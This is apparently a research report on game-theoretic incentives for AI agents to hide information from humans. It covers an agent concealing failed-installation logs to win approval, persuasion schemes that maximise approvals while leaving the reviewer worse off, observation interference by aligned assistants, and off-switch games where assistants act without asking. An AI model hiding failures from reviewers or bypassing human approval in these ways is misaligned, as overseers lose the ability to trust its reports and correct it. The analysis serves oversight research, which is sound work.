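Blackwell's order lets us distinguish an incentive to inform the human from an incentive to keep her uninformed. In this report, an agent has an *incentive to keep a human uninformed* if every optimal policy gives her a less informative observation than some available policy with the same other direct effects. This is a working term, related to the formal definitions of observation interference in the literature on assistants that share the human's goals.

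The comparison holds each of the agent's choices fixed. Under do(A = show) the log reveals the installation's state, and under do(A = hide) it is blank regardless of the state. One policy gives a less informative observation than another if it makes a less informative choice in at least one situation and never makes a more informative one. Without this convention, hiding only the logs of broken installations would count as fully informative, because anyone who knew the policy could infer "broken" from a blank log. The lenient human does not make this inference, and whether a human who does can protect herself is a separate question.

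When the human is lenient, every optimal policy for the self-interested agent hides the log if the installation is broken. The agent could instead show the log in every case without directly losing utility, so it has an incentive to keep her uninformed. The agent with the human's utility has no such incentive, because always showing the log is one of its optimal policies.

The requirement that *every* optimal policy be less informative excludes cases where the agent is indifferent. With a broken installation and the strict human, the self-interested agent gets 0 whether it hides the log or shows it, so it has no incentive to hide the log, although it might.

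The phrase "the same other direct effects" in the working definition excludes cases where an agent hides information for unrelated reasons. Ward and colleagues describe an AI system that reports on a diamond in a vault. It can state plainly whether the diamond is there, or give its location in coordinates too precise for the human to understand. Its reward is 1 for the coordinates and 0 for a plain statement, so it always gives the coordinates and the human has to guess. No available policy both earns the reward and informs her, so the working definition does not apply. The system also has no instrumental control incentive on her guess, because there is no causal path from her guess to its reward. Ward and colleagues still count this as an incentive to deceive, arising as a side effect.

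The definition is also limited to hiding information, so it doesn't cover every lie. It covers a log that always reads "works", because that log is as uninformative as a blank one. But a log that reads "broken" for every working installation and "works" for every broken one is as informative as a correct log, because swapping the labels recovers the correct log. The definition therefore doesn't cover it, even though a human who took it at face value would get every decision wrong.

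### How the prior changes the direction

Now suppose the agent cannot see the installation's state, so it must either show every log or hide every log. The human follows the log when she can read it and otherwise does whatever is best given p, the prior probability that the installation works. Approving a blank log gives her an expected utility of p − 2(1 − p), so she approves it only if p is above 2/3.

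| p | Value of the log to the human | Her response to a blank log | Agent gets if it always shows | Agent gets if it always hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Reject | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Reject | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | Approve | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Approve | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Approve | 0.9 | 1 |

At p = 0.8, the agent gains 0.2 by always hiding the log, so it has an incentive to keep her uninformed. At p = 0.6, it would lose 0.6 by hiding the log, so it has an incentive to show the log. In both cases, the graph is the same and the log is valuable to her. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the log in every row.

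When p is above 2/3, hiding the log raises the agent's expected payoff by 1 − p and lowers the human's by 2(1 − p). The log is worth most to her at p = 2/3, and the agent gains most from hiding it just above that point. Raising her penalty from 2 to 5 raises the threshold to 5/6.

An agent may thus inform a cautious human purely out of self-interest. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives a similar example in which a player judges each move by its worst possible outcome. Her opponent reveals information that changes which outcomes she considers possible, so she switches moves and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3. The opponent gains nothing by telling her anything else, because her choice can change only if the information raises the worst outcome of one move above that of the other.

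## Does hiding information work on a human who expects it?

The lenient human keeps approving blank logs even when they all come from broken installations. Someone who knew that the agent gains from approval would wonder why a log was blank. We therefore assume that the human knows the agent's utility and can change her policy, and look for policies that are best responses to each other.

### Why silence can count as bad news

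Economists have studied this problem in the context of sales. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but can't misstate them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him. The better the buyer thinks the product is, the more she buys, and the more she buys, the larger the salesman's commission.

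Suppose the log gives the software a score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the human installs the software on more machines when she expects a higher score. If the agent hid every log, she would expect a 3, so the agent would do better by showing a 4 or a 5. A blank log would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, and she would expect a 2, so the agent should show a 3 as well. That lowers her expectation for a blank log to 1.5, so the agent should also show a 2, after which a blank log can only mean a 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

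Milgrom's proof covers the general case. Let θ be the product's quality, x the salesman's data and r(x) what he reports. He could always report x in full, so in equilibrium his actual report must make the buyer at least as optimistic:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid x] \le \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid r(x)]$$

Both sides equal the expected quality E[θ] when averaged over all the data the salesman might have. If the right-hand side were ever larger, its average would be larger too, so the two sides are always equal and the salesman hides nothing that matters to the buyer. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman. In this equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with the salesman's report, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

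The proof needs the buyer to respond sensibly to every report, because there is also a Nash equilibrium in which she ignores everything the salesman tells her and he tells her nothing useful. Milgrom excludes it by requiring a *sequential equilibrium*, in which she must act in her own interest after any report, including one she didn't expect.

He also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. This assumption fails if the agent may have nothing to show. Suppose a fault blanks half of all logs at random. The agent then shows scores of 3 or more and hides a 1 or a 2. The human can't tell a hidden log from a faulty one, so when she sees a blank she expects a score of about 2.6. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, studies how senders handle this over time. Hiding bad news works only if the audience thinks the sender might have no news, so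 senders build a reputation for reticence, for instance by hiding good news too.

Limited attention weakens the result too. If the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's observations, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer correctly infers that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but she doesn't learn what they are.

Restaurants don't behave quite as the simple theory predicts. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study finding that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings don't disclose them, while somewhat lower-rated ones do, to stand out from those below. Theodore To (2005) offers a possible reason. When the audience has its own information about the sender, the weakest sender with good news has the most incentive to announce it, so announcing it can make a sender look bad. The paper tests this idea by looking at when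 university teachers use titles such as "Dr" in their voicemail greetings and syllabi.

### When approval is yes or no

The installation example breaks a different assumption. Milgrom's salesman earns more whenever the buyer thinks better of the product, but the agent gets 1 for any approval, however confident the human is. With a penalty of 2, the human approves if the installation works with probability above 2/3. At p = 0.8, she therefore approves a blank log if the agent hides everything. An agent with a working installation then has no reason to show its log, so the unravelling never starts.

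Blank logs keep their credibility only if enough of them come from working installations. If the agent hides all of its failures and a share w of its successes, the probability that an installation with a blank log works is

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{blank}) = \frac{0.8w}{0.8w + 0.2}$$

which reaches 2/3 at w = 1/2. If the agent hides fewer than half of its successes, she rejects blank logs. The agent then does better by showing every success, and she can infer every failure whether or not it shows them.

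There are two kinds of equilibrium at p = 0.8. In one, the agent hides all its failures and at least half its successes, and the human approves every blank log. The agent gets 1 and she gets 0.4. In the other, the agent shows every success and she rejects blank logs, and both get 0.8. She prefers the second, but suspecting the agent isn't enough to bring it about, because if the agent is hiding everything, rejecting blank logs lowers her payoff from 0.4 to 0. She would do better to announce in advance that she will reject every blank log, and stick to it, because the agent's best response is then to show its successes.

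At p = 0.6 she needs no such announcement. If she ever approved blank logs, the agent would hide all its failures, and then at most 60% of the installations behind blank logs would work, even if the agent hid all its successes too. She therefore rejects blank logs, the agent shows its successes, and both get 0.6. (The always-hide policy does survive as a Nash equilibrium if she would reject even a log that reads "works". Requiring a sequential equilibrium excludes it.)

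### Choosing a policy in advance

The agent can get more than 0.6 if it can commit to a policy before seeing the installation's state and the human knows the policy. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this kind of commitment. In its opening example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts if it is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the full outcome.

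A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and points to guilt with probability 3/7 when he is innocent. It points to guilt 60% of the time, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

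The agent can do the same with its logs. Suppose that at p = 0.6 it commits to hiding every success and three quarters of its failures. Blank logs then make up 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 of the total, and two thirds of them come from working installations. The human is indifferent about approving them. If she approves them, the approval rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Policy the agent commits to, at p = 0.6 | Share of blank logs that come from working installations | Agent gets | Human gets |
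|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | No blank logs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hide all successes and half the failures | 75% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hide all successes and three quarters of the failures | 67% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hide everything | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The agent hides its successes too because, if it hid only failures, the human could infer a failure from any blank log. The approval rate of 0.9 doesn't depend much on how she breaks the tie. If the agent hides 74% of its failures instead of 75%, she strictly prefers to approve, and the approval rate is still almost 0.9.

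Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the only constraint on a rational audience's beliefs is that they must average out to the prior. At p = 0.6, an agent that wants her to believe "2/3" as often as possible can therefore produce that belief at most 0.6 ÷ 2/3 = 0.9 of the time, if she is certain of failure otherwise. For any prior, the highest approval rate is

$$V(p) = \min\left(1, \tfrac{3}{2}p\right)$$

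In general, they plot the sender's expected payoff against the audience's belief and take the smallest concave function that is nowhere below that graph. Its height at the prior is the most the sender can get. Here the graph steps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 2/3, so the concave function, V, rises in a straight line up to the step and is flat after it. Raising the penalty from 2 to 5 moves the step to 5/6 and lowers the agent's best payoff at p = 0.6 from 0.9 to 0.72.

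The scheme fails if the agent can't commit to it. Once the agent sees that an installation is broken, it would rather hide the log than show it, even in the quarter of failures where the scheme has it show the log. A human who expects this sees a blank log, puts the probability that the installation works at 0.6, and rejects it. At p = 0.8, however, the agent already gets a payoff of 1 in the equilibrium where it hides everything, so commitment can't raise its payoff.

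Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is more common than it seems. Schools adopt coarse grading policies, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. A sender can still be free to conceal results, as long as the audience knows which test he ran and he can't forge the outcome. For example, an agent might run a test that all working installations and three quarters of broken ones pass. If the agent knows only the result of that test, it will show the passes, the human will treat silence as a fail, and the approval rate will again be 0.9. Every result the agent shows is genuine, so a reviewer in this position should ask how it chose its tests.

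Even where commitment is impossible, their calculation gives an upper bound on what the sender can gain from a rational audience. No other form of communication, including cheap talk and costly lies, does better than the best committed policy.

### Beliefs under a known policy

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that a human who knows an agent's policy and how the world works can form *calibrated* beliefs about its state. For example, if she assigns a probability of 2/3 to blank logs coming from working installations, two thirds of them do. This holds even when the agent engages in observation interference, meaning that it gives her a less informative observation than an otherwise equivalent action would have.

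The proof treats the agent as part of the environment. It expands the state of the world to include all that has happened so far and all the agent has observed. Since the human knows how the agent responds to its observations, she can compute how this larger state changes and use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each state given what she has seen. Emmons and colleagues study assistants that share the human's goals, but the proof doesn't use the reward, so the result also applies to a self-interested agent.

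Emmons and colleagues say "interference" instead of "deception" because interference can make the human more uncertain without making her beliefs miscalibrated. Whether a calibrated human can still be deceived depends on how one defines deception. Either way, interference can leave her worse off. When the agent hides every success and three quarters of its failures, her belief of 2/3 is exactly right, but she gets 0 instead of the 0.6 she would get with full logs.

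A deployed model whose weights no longer change has a fixed policy, but nobody can read that policy off the weights. The human could estimate it from experience if she eventually found out which blank logs had concealed failures. If the policy changes between rounds, as it does during training, Emmons and colleagues also require her to know the initial policy and the rule that updates it.

They do weaken the requirement in one respect. She doesn't need to know the policy itself if she has a calibrated prior over the policies the agent might have. Suppose p = 0.8, and she thinks 60% of agents hide every log while the other 40% hide only failures. When she sees a blank log, the probability that the installation works is

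$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.71$$

so she approves. If her prior matches the agents she deals with, she is right about 71% of the time on blank logs. But suppose she has only one agent and it hides only failures. Every installation with a blank log is then broken, and she approves them all, just as the lenient human does. Being calibrated across a population of agents does not protect her from the particular one in front of her, and for a new kind of system it is hard to say what the population would be.

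The calculation can also be infeasible. The expanded state in the proof records whole histories, so the number of possible states grows exponentially with time. With ten world states and ten possible observations for the agent, there are more than 10²⁰ possible expanded states after ten steps. The theorem establishes what an ideal reasoner could believe, but a busy reviewer will fall well short of that.

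### When being informed does harm

So far, access to the log has never left the human worse off, but in other games being informed can leave a player worse off because the other players know she is informed and act differently.

Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, takes an example from a textbook by the game theorist Martin Osborne. Player 1 can be trusting or cautious. Player 2 can play safe or bet on which of two equally likely states the world is in. With one choice of Osborne's numbers, the payoffs to players 1 and 2 are:

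| | Player 2 plays safe | Player 2 bets correctly | Player 2 bets wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is trusting | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 is cautious | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, betting gets player 2 an average of 1.5 when player 1 is trusting and 0.75 when player 1 is cautious. Playing safe is better for player 2 in both cases, so player 1 can be trusting, and both get 2. If player 2 is told the state and player 1 knows this, player 2 will always bet correctly, so player 1 becomes cautious. Player 1 then gets 1 and player 2 gets 1.5. Player 2 could have ignored the information and played safe, but player 1 has no reason to expect her to.

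A small change to the installation example has the same effect. Suppose attempting the installation lowers the agent's utility by 0.85, and the agent must decide whether to try without knowing if it will work. If the human will see an accurate log, the agent expects 0.8 − 0.85 = −0.05 from trying, so it doesn't try and both get 0. If she can't see the log, she approves everything at p = 0.8, so the agent expects 0.15 and goes ahead, and she gets 0.4. She is therefore better off giving up her access to the log, as long as the agent knows that she has.

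People seem to understand that giving up information can make another player more cooperative. *Strategic commitment to forgo information* describes an experiment in which pairs of participants saw two possible games, and each chose whether to learn, for free, which one they were about to play. Each player learned of the other's choice before the game began. Participants recognised the effect on cooperation, and their tendency to give up the information matched the predictions for rational players.

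Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know!'*, give examples in which information helps both players, helps only the player who gets it, helps only the player who doesn't, or hurts both. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, consider an outsider who knows something relevant to the game. They measure the outsider's power to manipulate the game by the set of outcomes he can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to reveal. Emmons and colleagues cite this paper for the point that, when interests compete, making something common knowledge can leave every player worse off.

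The harm is hard to quantify. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that changing what players observe can change the number of equilibria, so the choice of which equilibria to compare before and after the change is arbitrary. In the original installation example at p = 0.8, the human gets 0.4 without the log and either 0.4 or 0.8 with it, so her access is worth 0 or 0.4 depending on the equilibrium. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, rejects comparisons between two separate games. He shows that if both situations are parts of one larger game, a player can't be worse off in equilibrium when her information improves and nobody else's changes. Osborne's game doesn't meet this condition, because player 1 learns that player 2 knows the state.

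In some games, more information is also safe even if everyone knows about it. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) considers games in which one combination of payoffs is best for every player. The players can get those payoffs in equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. The guarantee covers only this best equilibrium, so the players could still end up in a worse one. If the players disagree about which feasible payoffs are best, the guarantee can fail. For any such set of payoffs, there is a game in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more.

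The installation example falls outside the safe class because the agent does best when the human approves everything, while she does best when she approves only what works. It would fall inside the class if the agent shared her utility function, since games with a common payoff always qualify. However, as Emmons and colleagues point out, the theorem covers only games in which all players move once and simultaneously, whereas an assistant's actions can change what the human sees before she chooses.

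## Would an assistant that shares the human's goals ever hide information?

Emmons and colleagues show that even an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants may hide information from her. When it knows more than she does and has no good way to tell her, the best way to help can be to hide part of what she would otherwise see. They also show that if the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't, it has no reason to hide anything, because a better-informed decision is better for both of them.

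### Partially observable assistance games

An *assistance game* has two players, a human and an AI assistant, who share a reward function. Only the human knows the function's parameters, θ, so the assistant has to infer them from what she does. The parameters might specify whether she prefers fast or stable software. Earlier analyses of these games, starting with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, assumed that both players see the full state of the world.

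In a *partially observable assistance game*, each player may see only part of it. At each step both players act, the state changes, and each receives an observation that can depend on the new state and on both actions. The assistant can therefore affect what the human sees. A pair of policies, one for each player, is optimal if it maximises the expected total reward

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t; \theta)\right]$$

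where s_t is the state at step t, a^H_t and a^A_t are the two players' actions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Drawn as a causal game, this is a graph in which the two players have the same utility, and θ has information links to the human's decisions but none to the assistant's.

### Interfering actions

An assistant's action is *observation-interfering* if another available action has the same effect on the state and immediate reward but gives the human a more informative observation (in Blackwell's sense), whatever she does. As in the working definition of an incentive to keep a human uninformed, requiring equal effects excludes cases where the assistant withholds information for unrelated reasons. A policy interferes *at the action level* if it ever takes an observation-interfering action.

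Emmons and colleagues point out some flaws in this definition. It ignores what the human already knows, so hiding the version number of her operating system counts as interference even if she saw it a minute ago and it can't have changed. The definition can also miss interference. If the assistant can show her either that old version number or a useful new message, but not both, showing the version number doesn't count as interference, because the version number can't be produced by adding noise to the new message. Emmons and colleagues consider these flaws minor because their examples and results don't depend on them.

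### The case for informing

In their first example, an assistant has to install CUDA, the software that lets programs run computations on Nvidia's graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off. It can switch logging on first. The installation succeeds half the time either way. With logging on, the human sees a message reporting success or failure, and otherwise she sees nothing. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works, −2 if it doesn't, and 0 if she doesn't run it.

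Without a message, she expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 from running the experiment, so she doesn't run it and both players get 0. With a message, she runs it only after a success, and both players expect 0.5. So in every optimal pair of policies, the assistant switches logging on, even though this reveals its failures. Leaving logging off counts as interference here, even though it was already off.

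The payoffs are the same as in the installation example, with a success rate of 0.5. At that rate, an agent that cares only about approval would switch logging on too, because a human who gets no message never runs the experiment. At a success rate of 0.8, such an agent would leave logging off, while an assistant that shares the human's payoff would still switch it on.

An assistant has *no private information* if the human can work out from her own observations everything the assistant has observed. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game with such an assistant has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant takes no interfering actions.

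The proof starts from any optimal pair in which neither player randomises; such a pair always exists. If the assistant takes an interfering action anywhere in this pair, the proof replaces that action with the more informative one. By definition, some noise turns the richer observation into the poorer one, so the human can add that noise herself and respond to the result exactly as before. The replacement action has the same effect on the state and the reward as the original, so the payoff is unchanged and the new pair is also optimal.

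Random noise adds a complication because the human has to remember the noise she drew at earlier steps, whereas an ordinary policy depends only on her observations and actions. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by showing that an ordinary policy can reproduce the behaviour of any policy with this kind of private memory.

The human must also know when to add the noise. If she knows everything the assistant has seen, and its policy is deterministic, she can work out when it would have interfered. But if the assistant knows something she doesn't, its choice to hide an entry may depend on that knowledge. In that case, a human who receives the full observation can't tell whether to add noise, and she loses what she could have inferred from the hiding.

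An agent with private information doesn't always have a reason to hide it. In the installation example, an agent that shares the human's utility loses nothing by always showing the log, because the log contains everything the agent knows that matters to her.

### A reason to filter the list

In the second example, the human has asked her computer which versions of CUDA she can install. Of the ten versions, some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. She sees which are available but doesn't know which are compatible. The assistant sees which are compatible, but it can only remove entries from her list before she reads it. She then tries to install one version, and both players get 1 if it is available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

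Suppose versions 1, 3, 5 and 8 are available, and versions 3, 8 and 9 are compatible. If the assistant removes every incompatible version, the human sees only 3 and 8, and either will work. The shortened list combines her information with the assistant's, so she succeeds every time. If the assistant removes nothing, she has to guess among the available versions. Emmons and colleagues assume that all combinations with at least one usable version are equally likely, which makes her guess right about 53% of the time.

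The assistant has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of entries to remove, and all of them except "remove nothing" count as interference. Since removing nothing yields only 0.53, every optimal pair of policies involves interference at the action level. The human installs any version on the list, as she would if she thought the list was complete, so she doesn't need a code or a prior agreement.

This matters for whether an incentive to hide information can serve as a proxy for deceptive intent. If the human's policy is to install any version on her list, all of the assistant's optimal policies remove entries, so the assistant has an incentive to keep her uninformed under this report's working definition. Yet its filtering nearly doubles her chance of success. An assistant that earned a commission on version 8 would also remove entries, and if she saw only version 8 on the list, she couldn't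 tell which kind of assistant she had. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they filter and let users override it.

The example also favours filtering because the human has no private preferences. In the formal version, θ has only one possible value, so the assistant can't be wrong about what she wants. If she had her own reasons for wanting version 5 and knew how to fix the incompatibility, the filter would remove the entry she was looking for.

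### Telling her instead

The assistant filters the list because it can't send the human messages. Emmons and colleagues prove that if it can report everything it observes to her without penalty, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interfering actions. In the package example, the assistant leaves the list unfiltered and sends her the compatible versions, and she picks one that appears in both the list and the message.

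The proof is almost the same as before. Once the assistant reports all its observations, the human knows when it would have interfered, so she can again take the richer observation and add the noise herself.

### Interference by a whole policy

The package example is consistent with the rule that a decision-maker never loses by seeing more. It seems to contradict the rule only when we measure the information in each action separately. If the human knows only that the assistant removed versions 1 and 2, the filtered list is less informative than the full one, because the assistant may have removed them at random. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer that every version left on the list will work.

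Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition that takes account of how the assistant's choices depend on what it sees. For a single step, the probability of the human's observation o in state s under the assistant's policy π is

$$P(o \mid s, \pi) = \sum_{o^A}\sum_{a} P(o^A \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid o^A)\,P(o \mid s, a)$$

where o^A is the assistant's observation and a is its action. The action-level definition compares the last factor, P(o | s, a), for different actions. The new definition compares the whole sum for different policies. A policy interferes *at the policy level* if, at some step, another way of choosing actions would have the same effect on the state and the reward but make this sum more informative about the state.

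By this standard the filter doesn't interfere, because the full list isn't more informative than the filtered one. A human can't tell from the full list which versions are compatible, or from the filtered list whether a missing version is unavailable or incompatible, so neither list can be produced from the other.

The policy-level definition also covers some omissions that the action-level one misses. Suppose the assistant knows that a door is locked. If it tries the handle where the human can see, she learns that the door is locked and nothing else changes, so Emmons and colleagues count leaving the handle alone as interference at the policy level. The action-level definition compares the two actions in every state, including those where the door is unlocked and trying the handle would open it. Because the actions have different effects in those states, the comparison doesn't apply.

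They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the policy level. Replacing a policy with a more informative one, as in the earlier proof, isn't enough, because there are infinitely many policies and the replacements might never end. The proof instead uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(P) = -\sum_{x} P(x)\log P(x)$$

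The proof takes the assistant's optimal choices at a given step and uses one that leaves the human with the least expected entropy about the state. No other optimal choice can be more informative, because it would then leave her with even less entropy. A suboptimal choice can't be more informative either, because she could add noise to what it showed her and get the same payoff as from the chosen one, which would make it optimal.

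This extends the single-agent result about the value of information to cooperation, but it guarantees only that at least one optimal pair is free of interference. Suppose the agent in the installation example shares the human's utility, and approving a broken installation carries no penalty for her. She can get 0.8 by approving everything, whether or not she sees any logs. An agent that hides every log is therefore part of an optimal pair, even though it interferes at both levels. Training that rewards only the payoff does not favor an agent that shows the logs over one that hides them.

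The guarantee is also of little use to a human who doesn't know the policy. A policy that hides only the logs of broken installations doesn't interfere at the policy level, but the lenient human still approves the blank logs. The working definition of an incentive to keep her uninformed avoids this problem by comparing individual choices, but as a result it also covers the helpful filter.

### Costly messages, misunderstandings and imperfect play

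Reading a message usually takes some effort. If reading the assistant's message lowers the two players' reward by a small amount c, they get 1 − c when the assistant explains which versions are compatible and 1 when it filters the list. Any positive c, however small, restores the incentive to filter. Emmons and colleagues give the human's time and effort as one reason they expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

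Their other reason is that humans and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. If the human mistakes a list of compatible versions for a list of versions to avoid, the message leaves her worse off than silence would. She can't misread the filtered list in this way. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains assistants to help build structures in Minecraft without being told the goal, describes the same difficulty on the assistant's side. Solving an assistance game requires a model of how people respond to the assistant, and an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could do badly with real users.

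The theorems also assume that the players have found the best pair of policies. When players share a payoff, an optimal pair is always a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium can be far from optimal. Suppose the agent in the original installation example has the human's utility. If the human approves everything regardless of the log and the agent hides every log, both get 0.4. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, but both could get 0.8 if they changed policies together.

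Finding an optimal pair is also hard. The general problem is NEXP-hard, so provably no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the game. If the players share all their private information, the problem probably becomes easier, which is another argument for letting them communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a tractable procedure can solve exactly. In these games, the human chooses actions that reveal her goal, the robot interprets them accordingly, and its uncertainty about the goal disappears in one step. This depends on each side reasoning correctly about the other.

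Computational difficulty doesn't reliably prevent interference. Emmons and colleagues note that working out which software is compatible may be complicated, but once the assistant knows, it can easily decide to filter the list.

### When the assistant doesn't ask

An assistant with private information may also leave the human out of a decision. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an assistant can act immediately, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it act or switch it off. Both players get the same payoff, and waiting never lowers that payoff when the human is rational and knows everything the assistant knows.

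Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption about what she knows. In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code for deleting them is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

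| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the human keeps the same policy and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies, so an assistant that shares her goals perfectly bypasses her half the time.

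The assistant waits and asks only when the code is modern, so a human who knows this policy learns from being asked that the code is modern.

The extreme cases are simple. If the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human knows about the state, some optimal pair has it always wait. If hers add nothing to what it knows, some optimal pair has it never wait. We might expect it to wait more often as she learns more, but Garber and colleagues show that it can wait less. In a variant of the example, there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code, again all equally likely:

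| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the assistant always waits, for an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, she can approve on 1.1 as well, which makes all her decisions right for type B code. For type A code, however, she would refuse a gain of 1 and accept a loss of 2, so the assistant does better by running type A code without asking. This raises the expected payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always waited.

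Letting the assistant send messages can also make it defer to the human less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant always waits for the human if it can't communicate. If it can choose between two messages, the probability that it waits can be made arbitrarily small. With three messages, which are enough to report everything it sees, it can go back to always waiting.

More information or a wider channel never lowers the payoff the players can reach with optimal play, so by that measure nothing has gone wrong in these examples. Garber and colleagues argue that deference still matters because the payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about, and she may then want the chance to refuse. *The Oversight Game* (2025) interprets their result as evidence that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably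 Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the assistant a small set of utilities chosen to guarantee that it accepts correction in an adapted version of the game.

All of Garber and colleagues' examples last one round and assume that asking for human feedback does not lower the payoff. They leave open how often such situations arise in practice. They do drop the assumption that the human draws conclusions from being asked, and consider one who judges the action only by what she sees herself. More information can lower this human's payoff. In one game, she and the assistant have a shared expected payoff of 1/3 when she can distinguish all three values of her part of the state, but 1/2 when she can distinguish only the worst value from the other two. With the finer information, she refuses the action at a value where it looks slightly bad on average, although the assistant knows when it would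 be good. With the coarser information, she approves the action at that value, and the assistant switches itself off when acting would do harm on balance. If the assistant could choose what she sees, it would give her the less informative observation.

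## What if the human chooses naively or makes mistakes?

With the filtered package list, the human only has to install something that is on it. In other games, the best joint plan may require her to use her own choices as signals to the assistant, or to choose correctly every time based on what she reads. Emmons and colleagues show that if she does neither, an assistant that shares her goals can have a reason to interfere with her observations even when it knows nothing that she doesn't.

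### Learning what she wants

A human *acts naively* if, whenever her choice has no effect on the state of the world, she takes the option with the highest immediate reward. She won't give up any reward to tell the assistant something, though an ideal player sometimes would. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac explain, the assistant's beliefs about the human's goal affect what it does, so her best action depends on those beliefs as well as on the situation.

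In Emmons and colleagues' example, the human has a job to run on a computing cluster and must choose between two machines, called nodes. Each node uses either graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs may be Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the brand, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her. Her own choice is worth 1 if she gets what she favours, and the assistant's later choice is worth 10 if it picks the type she favours.

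Suppose both nodes on offer are CPU nodes, one Intel and one AMD. If the human sees this, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant doesn't learn whether she prefers CPUs or GPUs. But the assistant can alter the display so that one of the nodes looks like a GPU node. She then picks the type she prefers, and the assistant learns what it needs for the later decision. The payoffs below assume that her brand and type preferences are independent, and that the assistant initially considers both options equally likely for each preference.

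| What she sees and does | Her choice | Assistant's later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True display, picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False display, picks her favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display, uses her pick as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display, also tells the assistant her preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false display makes her lose half a point on average, because her pick no longer depends on the brand. The display is still worthwhile unless the assistant is already more than 95% sure which type she prefers.

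In the third row, she picks the first node if she likes GPUs and the second if she likes CPUs, whatever the brands. This does as well as the false display, so honest optimal pairs of policies exist, as the theorem about assistants without private information requires. Emmons and colleagues consider these pairs implausible, because the two players would have to agree on the code beforehand and she would have to ignore which of the nodes in front of her she prefers. Their proposition is that in some games, every optimal pair has either a human who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes at both the action level and the policy level, and at least one optimal pair combines a naive human with an interfering assistant. This remains true even if the assistant can send her messages, because she has the information that the assistant lacks.

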